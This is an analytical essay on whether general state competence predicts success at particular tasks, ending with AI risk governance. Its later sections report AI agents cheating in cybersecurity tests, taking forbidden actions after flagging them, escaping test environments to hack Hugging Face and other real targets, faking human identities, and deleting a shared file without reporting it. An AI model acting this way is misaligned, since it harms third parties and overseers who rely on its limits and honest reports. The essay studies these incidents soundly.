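One explanation for the successful bans is that a thing is easy to ban if nobody much wants it. The rule has an obvious appeal. It fits chemical weapons, and it also fits the failure of the United States to ban alcohol in the 1920s. Other cases fit less well:

| Subject of the ban | Demand before the ban | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Low for most armies | Nearly universal treaty, some violations |
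| Biological weapons | Low in the United States, high in the Soviet Union | Treaty in 1972, followed by a huge secret Soviet programme |
| CFCs | High | Almost complete success |
| Nuclear weapons for new states | High in some countries | Partial success |
| Gain-of-function research | Low outside a small group of scientists | No global ban |

CFCs and nuclear weapons show that a ban can work without low demand. People wanted refrigerators, not CFCs in particular, so a ban became acceptable once companies could make substitutes. Many governments that might have wanted nuclear weapons mainly wanted security, which a powerful ally could provide. It may be more useful to ask whether people can get what they want another way, and whether any powerful country or company gains from the ban.

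Gain-of-function research shows that low demand isn't enough to produce a ban either. Although few people want this research, there has been little strong pressure to ban it. The United States suspended funding for some of it from 2014 to 2017. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered another pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy. That order weakens the argument that governments did nothing after the pandemic, but it covered only US federal funding and was far from a global ban.

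The rule is also easier to apply in hindsight, because people can take a ban's success as evidence that demand for the banned thing was weak. In 1980, when refrigerators and air conditioners across the rich world contained CFCs, a forecaster using the rule would probably have predicted that a global ban would fail.

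## What makes competence carry over between tasks, and what stops it?

Competence carries over when two tasks draw on the same money, staff or public trust, or when doing one well makes the other easier. It carries over less when only one task has a proven technique, when managers can check only one kind of work, or when only one task has powerful opponents. Correlations between countries' scores can't show which of these influences produced them, so they aren't enough to predict whether repairing one agency will help the others.

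### Three explanations for the same correlations

A single cause could affect a government's performance at every task, like Spearman's general ability. National hiring rules, for example, might give all agencies good officials or all agencies bad ones. The tasks could instead share some of their ingredients, as in Thomson's theory. If tax collection and vaccination each need ten unrelated, equally important ingredients and have five in common, performance in the two will correlate at 0.5.

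*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes that abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. A better short-term memory helps a child learn strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. Similarly, in government, reliable courts may encourage business, and businesses then pay the taxes that fund the courts. Van der Maas and colleagues ask in a footnote whether crises in the poorest countries have one underlying cause or come from many problems that affect one another.

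Two simulations modelled 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. In one, the limits on a person's abilities correlated at 0.5, as they might if they had a single cause, and no ability affected any other. In the other, the limits were unrelated, but each ability helped all the others grow a little. Both simulations produced correlations of about 0.5 between abilities, and a one-factor model fitted both sets of results well.

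More correlational data would not settle the matter. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) note in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a simple model of mutual support and a simple one-factor model imply exactly the same correlations. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that Spearman's and Thomson's models are also statistically indistinguishable, although they give very different accounts of how the brain works.

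The explanations differ in what they predict if someone improves a single capacity, such as tax collection:

| Explanation | Effect of a better tax office on other tasks | What would improve many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | None | Changing the cause, such as how the whole government hires |
| Shared ingredients | Helps only tasks that use the ingredient that improved | More of the most widely used ingredients |
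| Mutual support | Helps the tasks that tax collection supports, after a delay | Improving almost any capacity that supports many others |

Even when abilities support one another, improving one may bring only a small benefit to any other single task. In the simulation, each ability settles at its own limit plus 5% of the sum of the other 15 abilities. Raising one ability's limit by 1 point raises that ability by about 1.14 points and each of the others by about 0.19, only a sixth as much, despite the correlation of 0.5. The combined gain across the other 15 is 2.86 points, so a reformer who measured only one other task could easily miss most of the benefit.

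Following the same people over time can help separate the explanations. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports tests of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took part twice, about a year and a half apart. People with higher vocabulary scores improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners improved more at vocabulary. We would expect this pattern if the abilities support each other, but not if they only share a single fixed cause. But the psychologist Gilles Gignac has argued that the general factor is already stable by age three, whereas mutual support should make correlations grow during childhood. Van der Maas and a colleague dispute his premise.

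If government capacities strengthen one another, countries with unusually good tax offices should later improve more at other tasks. Correlations between capacities should also be weaker in newly formed states than in old ones, although many new states inherit working ministries from the governments they replace.

### Courts and tax offices

The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson developed the best-known argument that state capacities support each other, in *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009) and later work. They distinguish the capacity to raise taxes from legal capacity, which includes enforcing contracts and protecting property. Better courts make trade and lending safer, so the economy grows and there is more income to tax. A better tax office collects a larger share of any extra income, which gives the government more reason to improve the courts.

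Suppose a country's income is 100 with weak courts and 120 with strong ones, and that a weak tax office can collect 10% of it and a strong one 20%. Annual revenue is then:

| | Weak tax office | Strong tax office |
|---|---|---|
| Weak courts | 10 | 20 |
| Strong courts | 12 | 24 |

Suppose strong courts add 2 to yearly revenue if the tax office is weak and 4 if it is strong, while a strong tax office adds 10 if the courts are weak. Strong courts cost 3 a year and a strong tax office costs 10.5. A government interested only in revenue would reject either reform alone but adopt both together, because together they bring in 14 and cost 13.5. In a neighbouring country where the tax office costs 11.5, the two reforms would cost 14.5, so the government would adopt neither. A small difference in the cost of one capacity leads to a large difference in both, and a researcher comparing the two countries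 would find that strong courts and strong tax offices go together.

Besley and Persson's theory also includes causes that affect both capacities. A threat of war, for example, gives every group in a country a reason to want a well-funded state, and so encourages investment in both. But rulers who expect to lose power soon may avoid building a tax office that their opponents could use against them.

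The argument fits Hanson and Sigman's figures, which imply a correlation of about 0.51 between law and order and tax revenue. But it gives less reason to expect a link between courts and disease testing, because although tax revenue can pay for laboratories, a laboratory that makes a good test does little for the courts.

### Money, staff and trust

Thomson could not say what the mental ingredients in his model were. Tredoux (2025) points out that Thomson never claimed to describe how the mind physically works, and argues that the model in effect restates Spearman's ideas. The ingredients of government are easier to identify. Money, skilled staff and public trust are probably among the most widely shared.

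Money is the easiest resource to move between tasks, but it helps only if what the task needs is for sale. In 2020 the United States could pay companies to develop vaccines because some companies were able to do it. But in March of that year, no amount of money could have immediately bought enough masks for everyone, because there was a worldwide shortage.

Skilled staff are harder to move between tasks. An accountant or project manager can be useful in most ministries, but a virologist can't do much for the tax office. Staff can also do only one job at a time, as American health departments found in December 2020. Countries with more health workers tend to do better at both contact tracing and vaccination, so the two are positively correlated across countries. But within one country in a given month, assigning more people to tracing leaves fewer to vaccinate, so one can improve while the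 other gets worse.

Trust is different because using it for one task does not leave less for another. It helps with tasks that need the public's cooperation, such as persuading infected people to stay at home, but not with technical tasks such as keeping viral material out of a test kit. Bollyky and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since trust predicted how many people caught COVID-19 but not what share of infected people died. Trust also lets failure at one task carry over to another. If a government gives bad advice about masks, fewer people may believe its advice about vaccines.

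How much an ingredient of competence helps depends on how a task's steps combine. Williams (2020), in *Beyond State Capacity*, notes that when everyone on a team must do their part correctly, the effects of their abilities multiply. A task with ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds only 35% of the time. Making one step perfect raises that to 39%, while raising every step to 95% raises it to 60%. Long tasks therefore benefit greatly from improvements to every step, such as better staff throughout an agency. A single bad step can also ruin them, as happened when one component of the CDC's test failed.

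### Is there a general ability in small groups?

Psychologists have tested for a general ability in groups of two to six people, which are much easier to study than governments. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues had 699 people in 192 groups solve puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgments and negotiate over limited resources. In the first study, which had 40 groups of three, the average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.28, and one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. In the second, which had 152 groups, one factor accounted for 44%.

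The 43% makes the factor look stronger than it is. If five tasks all correlate at 0.28, the largest factor must account for (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or 42%, of the variance, whatever causes the correlations. It would account for 20% even if the tasks were completely unrelated. The correlation of 0.28 is more useful, and it implies a typical loading of about 0.53.

A better test is whether the general factor predicts later performance. A group's score on the factor correlated at 0.52 with how well it later played checkers against a computer, compared with only 0.18 for its members' average intelligence. Across both studies, groups with higher scores had members who were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Among the groups for which Woolley and colleagues recorded speaking turns, those with a few dominant speakers scored lower.

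Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six samples with 487 groups and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range of tasks. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) is a reply to their reanalysis. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that a general factor might exist but doubted that it was new. They ran three studies with 106 groups in all, and *High-performing teams* quotes their finding that members' average intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences in group intelligence.

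*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined the available evidence and found that a group's score on the general factor had an average correlation of 0.26 with its performance on other tasks, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.40. At 0.26, a group one standard deviation below average on the general factor would have about a 39% chance of being above average on a new task. The correlation for members' average intelligence was only 0.06, although earlier reviews of group performance had found 0.28.

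Rowe and colleagues also found that every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Most of the studies were too small to detect the expected correlations, so some failures are unsurprising. The difference between the two groups' results is still a reason for caution.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analysed a larger dataset of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of this factor was how well members worked together, ahead of their individual skills. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent replication. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), a later analysis of the same number of people and groups, favoured a hierarchy with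 three narrower factors, which it identifies as memory, attention and reasoning.

The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. A comparison of 21 experiments found a general ability across well-structured tasks, but several separate abilities across ill-structured ones. Most of what governments do in a crisis is ill-structured.

Unlike a few volunteers who meet for an afternoon, an agency has years to develop habits and thousands of staff who may never meet. But the dispute suggests that, to improve at many tasks, a government should recruit abler people if Bates and Gupta are right, and focus more on how its people work together if Riedl and colleagues are right.

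### Rockets, vaccines and reading lessons

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city neighbourhoods. He attributed this partly to politics and bad organisation, but also to a lack of knowledge. Engineers understood rockets well enough to design one, test it and fix what went wrong, but nobody had an equally reliable method for teaching disadvantaged children to read. A government might therefore put the same effort and talent into both problems and succeed only with the rocket.

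Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson developed this idea in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (2008). They argue that technology is most likely to solve a social problem under three conditions:

- The technology itself contains most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives the injection, whereas a teaching method depends heavily on the teacher.
- People can judge the results by clear and fairly uncontroversial standards.
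- Researchers already have a standard technique that works, and can concentrate on improving it.

Vaccines usually meet the first two conditions, but not always the third. By 2020, researchers had spent more than three decades looking for an HIV vaccine without producing one that regulators could approve. They had excellent laboratories and plenty of money, but no earlier vaccine that worked against HIV. For COVID-19, companies could build on their existing technologies and on research into related viruses. So even vaccine development is too broad for a forecaster to treat as one task.

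### Whether anyone can see the work

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by what their managers can observe. Sometimes managers can see the work, meaning what staff do each day. Sometimes they can see the results, meaning what changes in the world because of it. This gives four types of agency:

| | Results are visible | Results are hard to see |
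|---|---|---|
| Work is visible | Production agencies, such as a tax or pensions office | Procedural agencies, such as an army in peacetime |
| Work is hard to see | Craft agencies, such as an army at war | Coping agencies, such as a school or a diplomatic service |

A pensions office can count its payments and check whether they are correct. An army in peacetime can inspect its soldiers' drill but can't be sure they would win a war. In battle, commanders can't watch every soldier, but they soon learn who won. A head teacher rarely sees what happens in a classroom and may never know how much a particular teacher helped a particular child.

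An agency can mistake visible procedures for results, especially if it rarely faces a real test. Outside assessors can make the same mistake, which may be why countries' scores for emergency response operations had almost no correlation with their COVID-19 death rates.

Arturo Israel, who worked at the World Bank, reached a similar conclusion from evaluations of the bank's projects. In *Institutional Development* (1987), he argued that organisations perform better at tasks with high "specificity". *Where Are 'Pockets' of Effective Agencies Likely in Weak Governance States* (Leonard 2008) summarises these as tasks whose effects are intense, immediate, easy to identify and focused on a group that knows it is affected. An airline and its passengers may find out very quickly if mechanics service a jet engine badly. When a harvest fails months after an official advised the farmers, poor advice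 is only one of several possible causes. In Israel's view, even a poor country with a weak government may run a decent airline, while rich countries struggle with the least specific tasks.

This is mainly a claim about which tasks are easier, so it doesn't rule out a general factor. Specificity weakens the correlation between tasks if it makes countries' results more alike. When nearly every country services jet engines well, the small remaining differences may reflect luck or local conditions more than general competence.

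The evidence that the type of task determines performance is mixed. Leonard hypothesises a ranking of public services by how likely they are to be done well in a weak state, with curative medicine among the most likely. But he also reports that Merilee Grindle, who studied effective organisations in developing countries, did not find that an organisation's function predicted success well. In Kenya in the 1970s and early 1980s, some state-backed agricultural companies performed very well while others did badly, in the same sector and under the same government. Differences in management or political support are more likely than the type of task to explain that gap.

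Israel hoped that managers could make vague tasks more specific, for instance by setting measurable targets. Leonard notes that later research found harmful side effects. A school that rewards teachers for test scores may raise scores without educating children better.

### Priority, opponents and practice

Governments do better at what their leaders care about. Leonard cites historians who found that Britain had a highly professional navy for more than a century before it reformed its army, where patronage was widespread. They also found that it took another 50 years to begin reforming the civil service. Under Brazil's military dictatorships, the agencies that promoted industry worked very well while those that provided social services were in disarray. Both countries evidently had some of the people and money that could have improved the weaker agencies, but their rulers used them elsewhere.

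Opposition also differs between tasks. Leonard's review suggests that organisations are more likely to succeed when they create new benefits than when they take from one group to give to another. A reform is also more likely to survive if people see its benefits before they feel its burdens. A new vaccine offers most people a benefit, while a ban on dangerous research immediately burdens a few people who know what they are losing. The public gains from the ban only if it prevents a disaster, and people can't see a disaster that was prevented.

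An agency protected from political interference can hire on merit and make technical decisions without politicians overruling them. Pockets of effectiveness often depend on this protection, but a law declaring an agency independent may do little to provide it. According to Leonard, many state-owned agricultural companies had formal independence, but in many countries only a few could keep politicians out. He argues that agencies have to earn their autonomy by convincing powerful groups that their work is worth protecting. This may be easier for a central bank than for a public health agency, because financiers notice bad monetary policy every day, while most people think about epidemics only when one occurs.

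Practice helps most when the next task closely resembles the last. Even within the CDC, the laboratory that made the COVID-19 test was not the one with yearly practice making flu tests. Some routines, such as keeping accurate records, do carry over to almost any task. But Williams also cites research suggesting that practices that helped in one set of conditions can make it harder to adapt to another. For example, an agency used to waiting for complete evidence may approve ordinary medicines well but respond too slowly in an epidemic.

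### Is "capacity" too coarse a concept?

Williams accepts that state capacity is useful for comparing countries over long periods, but thinks it explains little about whether a government will carry out a particular policy. The concept treats a state as one person with a certain amount of skill, when it is made up of officials who have their own aims, know different things and have to coordinate. These officials also answer to several people and institutions, such as a president, a legislature, the courts and the press, who may keep fighting over a policy long after it becomes law.

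His best example is healthcare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, which failed at its launch in October 2013. By any general measure, the government had a great deal of capacity. It also had many people with the right technical skills and money to hire more, and the website was one of its top priorities. But officials made decisions late, gave contractors inconsistent instructions and apparently hid important information from one another. Politicians had also set an unrealistic timetable, and nobody was clearly in charge.

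The example shows that neither capacity nor political priority is enough, but it is one case, which Williams chose because it went wrong. The recovery gives more support to the idea of general capacity. Within about two months, a team of government staff and outside engineers had the website working for most users, which might have taken far longer in a country with fewer skilled people or less money. General capacity may predict how well a government recovers from a failure better than it predicts whether the first attempt succeeds.

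Williams also distinguishes capacity from performance. Researchers can measure what an agency has done, but they have to guess at its capacity, which is what it could do under conditions that nobody has fully described. Forecasting from past performance avoids some of that guesswork but still assumes that the performance will continue. Among private firms, present and future performance are positively correlated, though far from perfectly. Williams found little comparable evidence for public agencies beyond isolated case studies.

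### Vaccines, contact tracing and a research ban

On this account, COVID-19 vaccine development should have gone well in a rich country. The vaccine itself produced most of the benefit, trials gave a clear measure of success, companies had existing technologies to build on, and the programme had money and strong political support. Contact tracing should have been harder. It depended on the public's trust, on whether infected people could afford to stay at home, and on thousands of private conversations that managers could hardly supervise. Nobody could directly count the infections it prevented. Countries that had practised on SARS or MERS should have had an advantage. A ban on gain-of-function research should have been harder still in some respects, although it needed little money and few staff. No technology could replace political agreement, the ban's benefits would be invisible, the scientists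 affected had a clear reason to object, and few voters were demanding it.

These explanations fit the results partly because the results are already known. In early 2020, the fastest vaccine on record, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop, so the same reasoning would have supported a forecast of eventual success but not of success by December. It would have done worse on disease testing, where nearly every factor on the list pointed to success. A test is a precise technical product, laboratories can quickly check whether it works, the basic method already existed, and the CDC had long experience of making tests. Only someone who knew the state of the CDC's laboratory would have had good reason to expect the failure.

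## Does a society's general competence predict how it will handle AI risk?

A society's general competence probably predicts how it will handle AI risk, but only loosely, because the work involves several different tasks and a few government offices and companies do most of what matters. No study seems to have scored countries on how well they control advanced AI, so forecasters have to rely on the nature of the tasks, indices that measure something else, and a short track record. So far, governments have given AI more attention than they gave to preparing for the next pandemic, but they have adopted few binding rules.

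### Five tasks

The tasks differ in how easily people can see the results, who resists action and which institutions do the work:

| Task | Can people see the results? | Who opposes or resists it? | Who does the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Partly, since tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't prove there is none | Companies in a hurry to release a model | Government testing institutes, AI companies, private auditors |
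| Writing and enforcing rules | Laws and fines are visible, but the disasters they prevent are not | Some AI companies, and politicians who fear falling behind rivals | Legislatures, regulators, the European Commission |
| Securing AI companies | Only if someone detects a breach and reports it | Few people openly, though security costs money and slows staff down | Company security teams, sometimes with government help |
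| Reaching international agreement | Signatures are visible, but compliance is hard to check | Governments that hope to lead in AI | Diplomats and heads of government |
| Doing alignment research | Partly for today's models, hardly at all for more powerful ones | Few people openly, though it competes for staff and computing power | AI companies, universities, nonprofits |

These tasks mainly share a need for people who understand advanced AI. A testing institute needs them, and so does a regulator judging a company's safety plan. A country with many such people should have an advantage at several of the tasks, though less so at diplomacy, which mostly needs other skills. But AI companies can usually pay more than governments, so a country may have many experts and few of them in public service.

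Some of the tasks also depend on one another. A law against releasing dangerous models achieves little if nobody can tell which models are dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a proposed American testing requirement would bind companies only as far as the government's testers could keep up with new releases. But success at one task can make another less urgent. If researchers found a reliable way to align powerful models, governments would need less from treaties.

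Alignment research is probably the hardest of the five to judge, because nobody can run a trial on an AI system that doesn't exist yet, whereas vaccine developers could test their product on the people it was meant to protect. In that respect, alignment research is closer to Nelson's example of teaching children to read than to his example of building rockets.

### Roughly five companies

Gingerich warns that a national average may misdescribe the agency responsible for a task, and this applies strongly to AI. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models. Most of them are American, so the general quality of American institutions can't explain why one American lab is more careful than another.

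The usefulness of a national average depends on how many organisations determine the result. In the transport example, agencies' deviations from their national average had twice the standard deviation of the averages themselves. The same assumption gives these rough figures:

| What determines the result | Correlation with the national average | Chance that a country one standard deviation below average gets a better than average result |
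|---|---|---|
| One organisation | 0.45 | 31% |
| The weakest of five organisations | 0.60 | 23% |
| The average of five organisations | 0.75 | 13% |
| The average of 30 organisations | 0.94 | Less than 1% |

The weakest of five organisations is easier to predict than a single organisation because the lowest of five random draws varies less than one draw. It is also, on average, 1.16 standard deviations worse than a typical organisation. A very competent country could therefore still have one careless developer, and each new developer makes that more likely.

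### Readiness to use AI

The best-known international comparison is the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, which scores 174 countries from 0 to 1 using data as of 2023. The score is the average of a country's scores for digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and regulation. It rises steeply with income. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (Vota, 2026) gives averages of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries.

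The score is also bound to rise with government effectiveness, because the IMF includes a rating of it in the regulation part. If the three measures in that part have equal weight, this rating makes up a twelfth of the total. The index also includes the reliability of the postal service, which is close to what Chong measured with undeliverable letters. Some correlation between the index and general competence is therefore built in, and that correlation is not evidence that competent governments control AI better.

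The index's indicators include mobile phone subscriptions, science graduates, research spending and average tariffs. None of them measures control, such as whether anyone tests dangerous models or can stop their release. The IMF says the index measures readiness to adopt AI, not leadership in inventing it, and advises against using it for rankings.

News coverage ranked countries anyway. NDTV reported scores of 0.80 for Singapore, 0.78 for Denmark, 0.77 for the United States and 0.63 for China, which came 31st. These scores don't show how much each country's decisions matter to AI risk. China's will probably matter far more than Denmark's, because China has some of the strongest AI developers outside the United States and Denmark has none.

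Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes a separate index of governments' readiness for AI. The 2024 edition rated 188 countries on how well prepared their governments were to use AI in public services. Government effectiveness was also one of its indicators, so it has the same built-in correlation. The United States came first, as it had in the GHS Index the year before the COVID-19 pandemic.

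Some countries score much better on the IMF's index than their economies would predict. In the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, the economist Pierre Mandon compares the scores with economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. He finds 24 countries that score higher than predicted, including Singapore, Ghana and Rwanda, while the United States scores only as well as predicted. The 24 stand out most for their regulation scores, and Mandon concludes that deliberate policy matters. Rwanda, for example, has an office for responsible AI despite being very poor. But the regulation score includes government effectiveness, so good government in general, rather than AI policy, may explain why some of the 24 stand out.

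Export Finance Australia's *Advanced economies lead the way in AI preparedness* argues that richer countries' stronger institutions let them manage AI's risks better, but the risks it covers are job losses. Rich governments are used to retraining workers and paying unemployment benefits, but not to containing an AI system that breaks into other people's computers.

Readiness to use AI could even increase the danger, since a country that quickly puts AI into its banks and power grid would suffer more damage when something goes wrong. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, treats adopting AI and managing its large-scale risks as two separate races. He argues that a slower adopter could come out ahead by suffering fewer accidents. He also cites a survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter made at least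 moderate use of AI agents, systems that act on their own, and one in five had a mature way of governing them. Those figures would be reassuring only if the companies using agents were also the ones with mature governance.

### The government testers

Britain and the United States both set up institutes to test advanced AI in late 2023. In July 2026 the British one, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), published an analysis of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. Every frontier model tested had tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway.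 AISI treats its figures as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

The institute was good at finding this behaviour but less good at containing it. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 5 August that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's cybersecurity tests. The agents created false human identities to manipulate people, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026). Even a small, specialised agency can therefore be much better at one part of its job than at another. The CDC, similarly, could design a test but not supply working kits. To its credit, the institute published a report on the incident.

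The American institute is less secure. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would establish CAISI in law and have the commerce secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Without such a law, a new administration could more easily change CAISI's work or close it.

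Either institute could become a pocket of effectiveness. There are only about five leading developers to test, so a small group of skilled people might cover most of the industry, however well the rest of the government works. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by private assessors, who would have to build an industry from scratch. The White House has nevertheless told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had also kept its own framework for evaluating frontier models secret, so outsiders will find it hard to judge the quality of the government's tests.

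### American rules

American AI policy has changed direction several times in three years. President Biden signed an order on the safety of frontier AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That summer the Senate Commerce Committee tried to make some broadband funding conditional on states not regulating AI for ten years, but the full Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan.

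Anyone who judged the United States only by what Congress had passed would miss the laws that some states passed, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these two with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the states' in that it didn't require anyone to have suffered harm, but narrower in that it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

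*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that federal officials' attitudes changed sharply after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The model had unprecedented hacking abilities, and the administration had spent months dismissing concerns about such risks. Congress also moved quickly at first. A formal bill on frontier AI came seven weeks after the draft Great American AI Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. Sponsors from both parties introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

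Progress then slowed. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had left committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

By 4 December there were three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

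| Proposal | Who would test models | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm that models do to others |

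The SAFE AI Act is the strongest, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. The power to order an emergency halt to a dangerous model would start almost immediately.

General competence can't explain these changes of direction, because American courts, tax collection and official statistics changed far less between 2023 and 2026 than AI policy did. A country's general competence may help predict the average quality of its policies over many years, but it is a poor guide to what politicians will do about one problem in a particular year.

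### Europe and the United Nations

The European Union already has some of the powers that members of Congress are proposing. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, so it is unclear how much the Commission can do.

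In the EU, the competence of one office matters more than a country's average competence. Member states range from Denmark to Bulgaria in government capacity, but the same Commission staff apply these rules to AI developers in all of them.

Countries find it easier to cooperate on technical work than to agree on limits. Several governments' testing institutes have run joint exercises on AI agents, with Singapore leading on fraud and Britain on cybersecurity. But international meetings shifted from safety towards investment and adoption after the first AI summit in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

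On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

This is evidence about AI treaties, because powerful states want autonomous weapons and would probably want advanced AI even more. It is much weaker evidence about the other four tasks, since Britain could have an excellent testing institute and still fail to persuade the United States and Russia to sign a treaty.

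### What a cheating score shows about a company

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows some comparison between AI developers. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

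These are some of the results for the 20 models:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The developer matters, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But two Google models are 54.8 percentage points apart, almost as far as the best and worst models in the test, so knowing only that Google made a model would have been little help in predicting its score. Some of the gap may be improvement over time, because Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation.

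Small differences between scores mean little. If a model always cheated in some scenarios and never in others, a score of 4.1% from 25 scenarios would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Another set of scenarios might therefore reverse the order of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would be very unlikely to eliminate the gap between 8.0% and 62.8%.

The result also depends heavily on the test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it examined from one cybersecurity benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. The two percentages have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable. Within the second study, though, stricter instructions cut one measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, even though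 four models cheated more. NIST warns that its figures are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model", and they are even weaker evidence about a company.

A company can also have well-behaved models but be careless in other ways. OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate, but in July 2026 its agents escaped from a supposedly secure environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Moody reports that other OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate, and that OpenAI seems to have known this for many months before disclosing it. The agents in these incidents ran on earlier models, and OpenAI may have improved since. But training a model not to cheat is a different job from containing experimental agents or telling the public about accidents, so success at the first doesn't guarantee success at the others.

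Disclosure is a particular problem because outsiders see only what a company or a hacked victim reveals. In September 2026, campaign organisations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and called for mandatory, independent audits (ARI 2026). The signatories already favoured regulation, but the wiki incident supports their point.

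Forecasters need to know how far behaviour carries over from one task to another, for models as well as governments. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. If so, Gray Swan's scores may help predict how a given model will behave elsewhere, even if they reveal little about the rest of the company's work.

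### Why did AI get the attention that pandemics didn't?

Governments responded very differently to two dangers that the philosopher Toby Ord considers among the gravest facing humanity. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord explains that biosecurity experts had expected a period of panic after COVID-19, followed by neglect. They planned to protect some of the money raised during the panic for later years and to spend it on a wide range of diseases. But the panic never came, and spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

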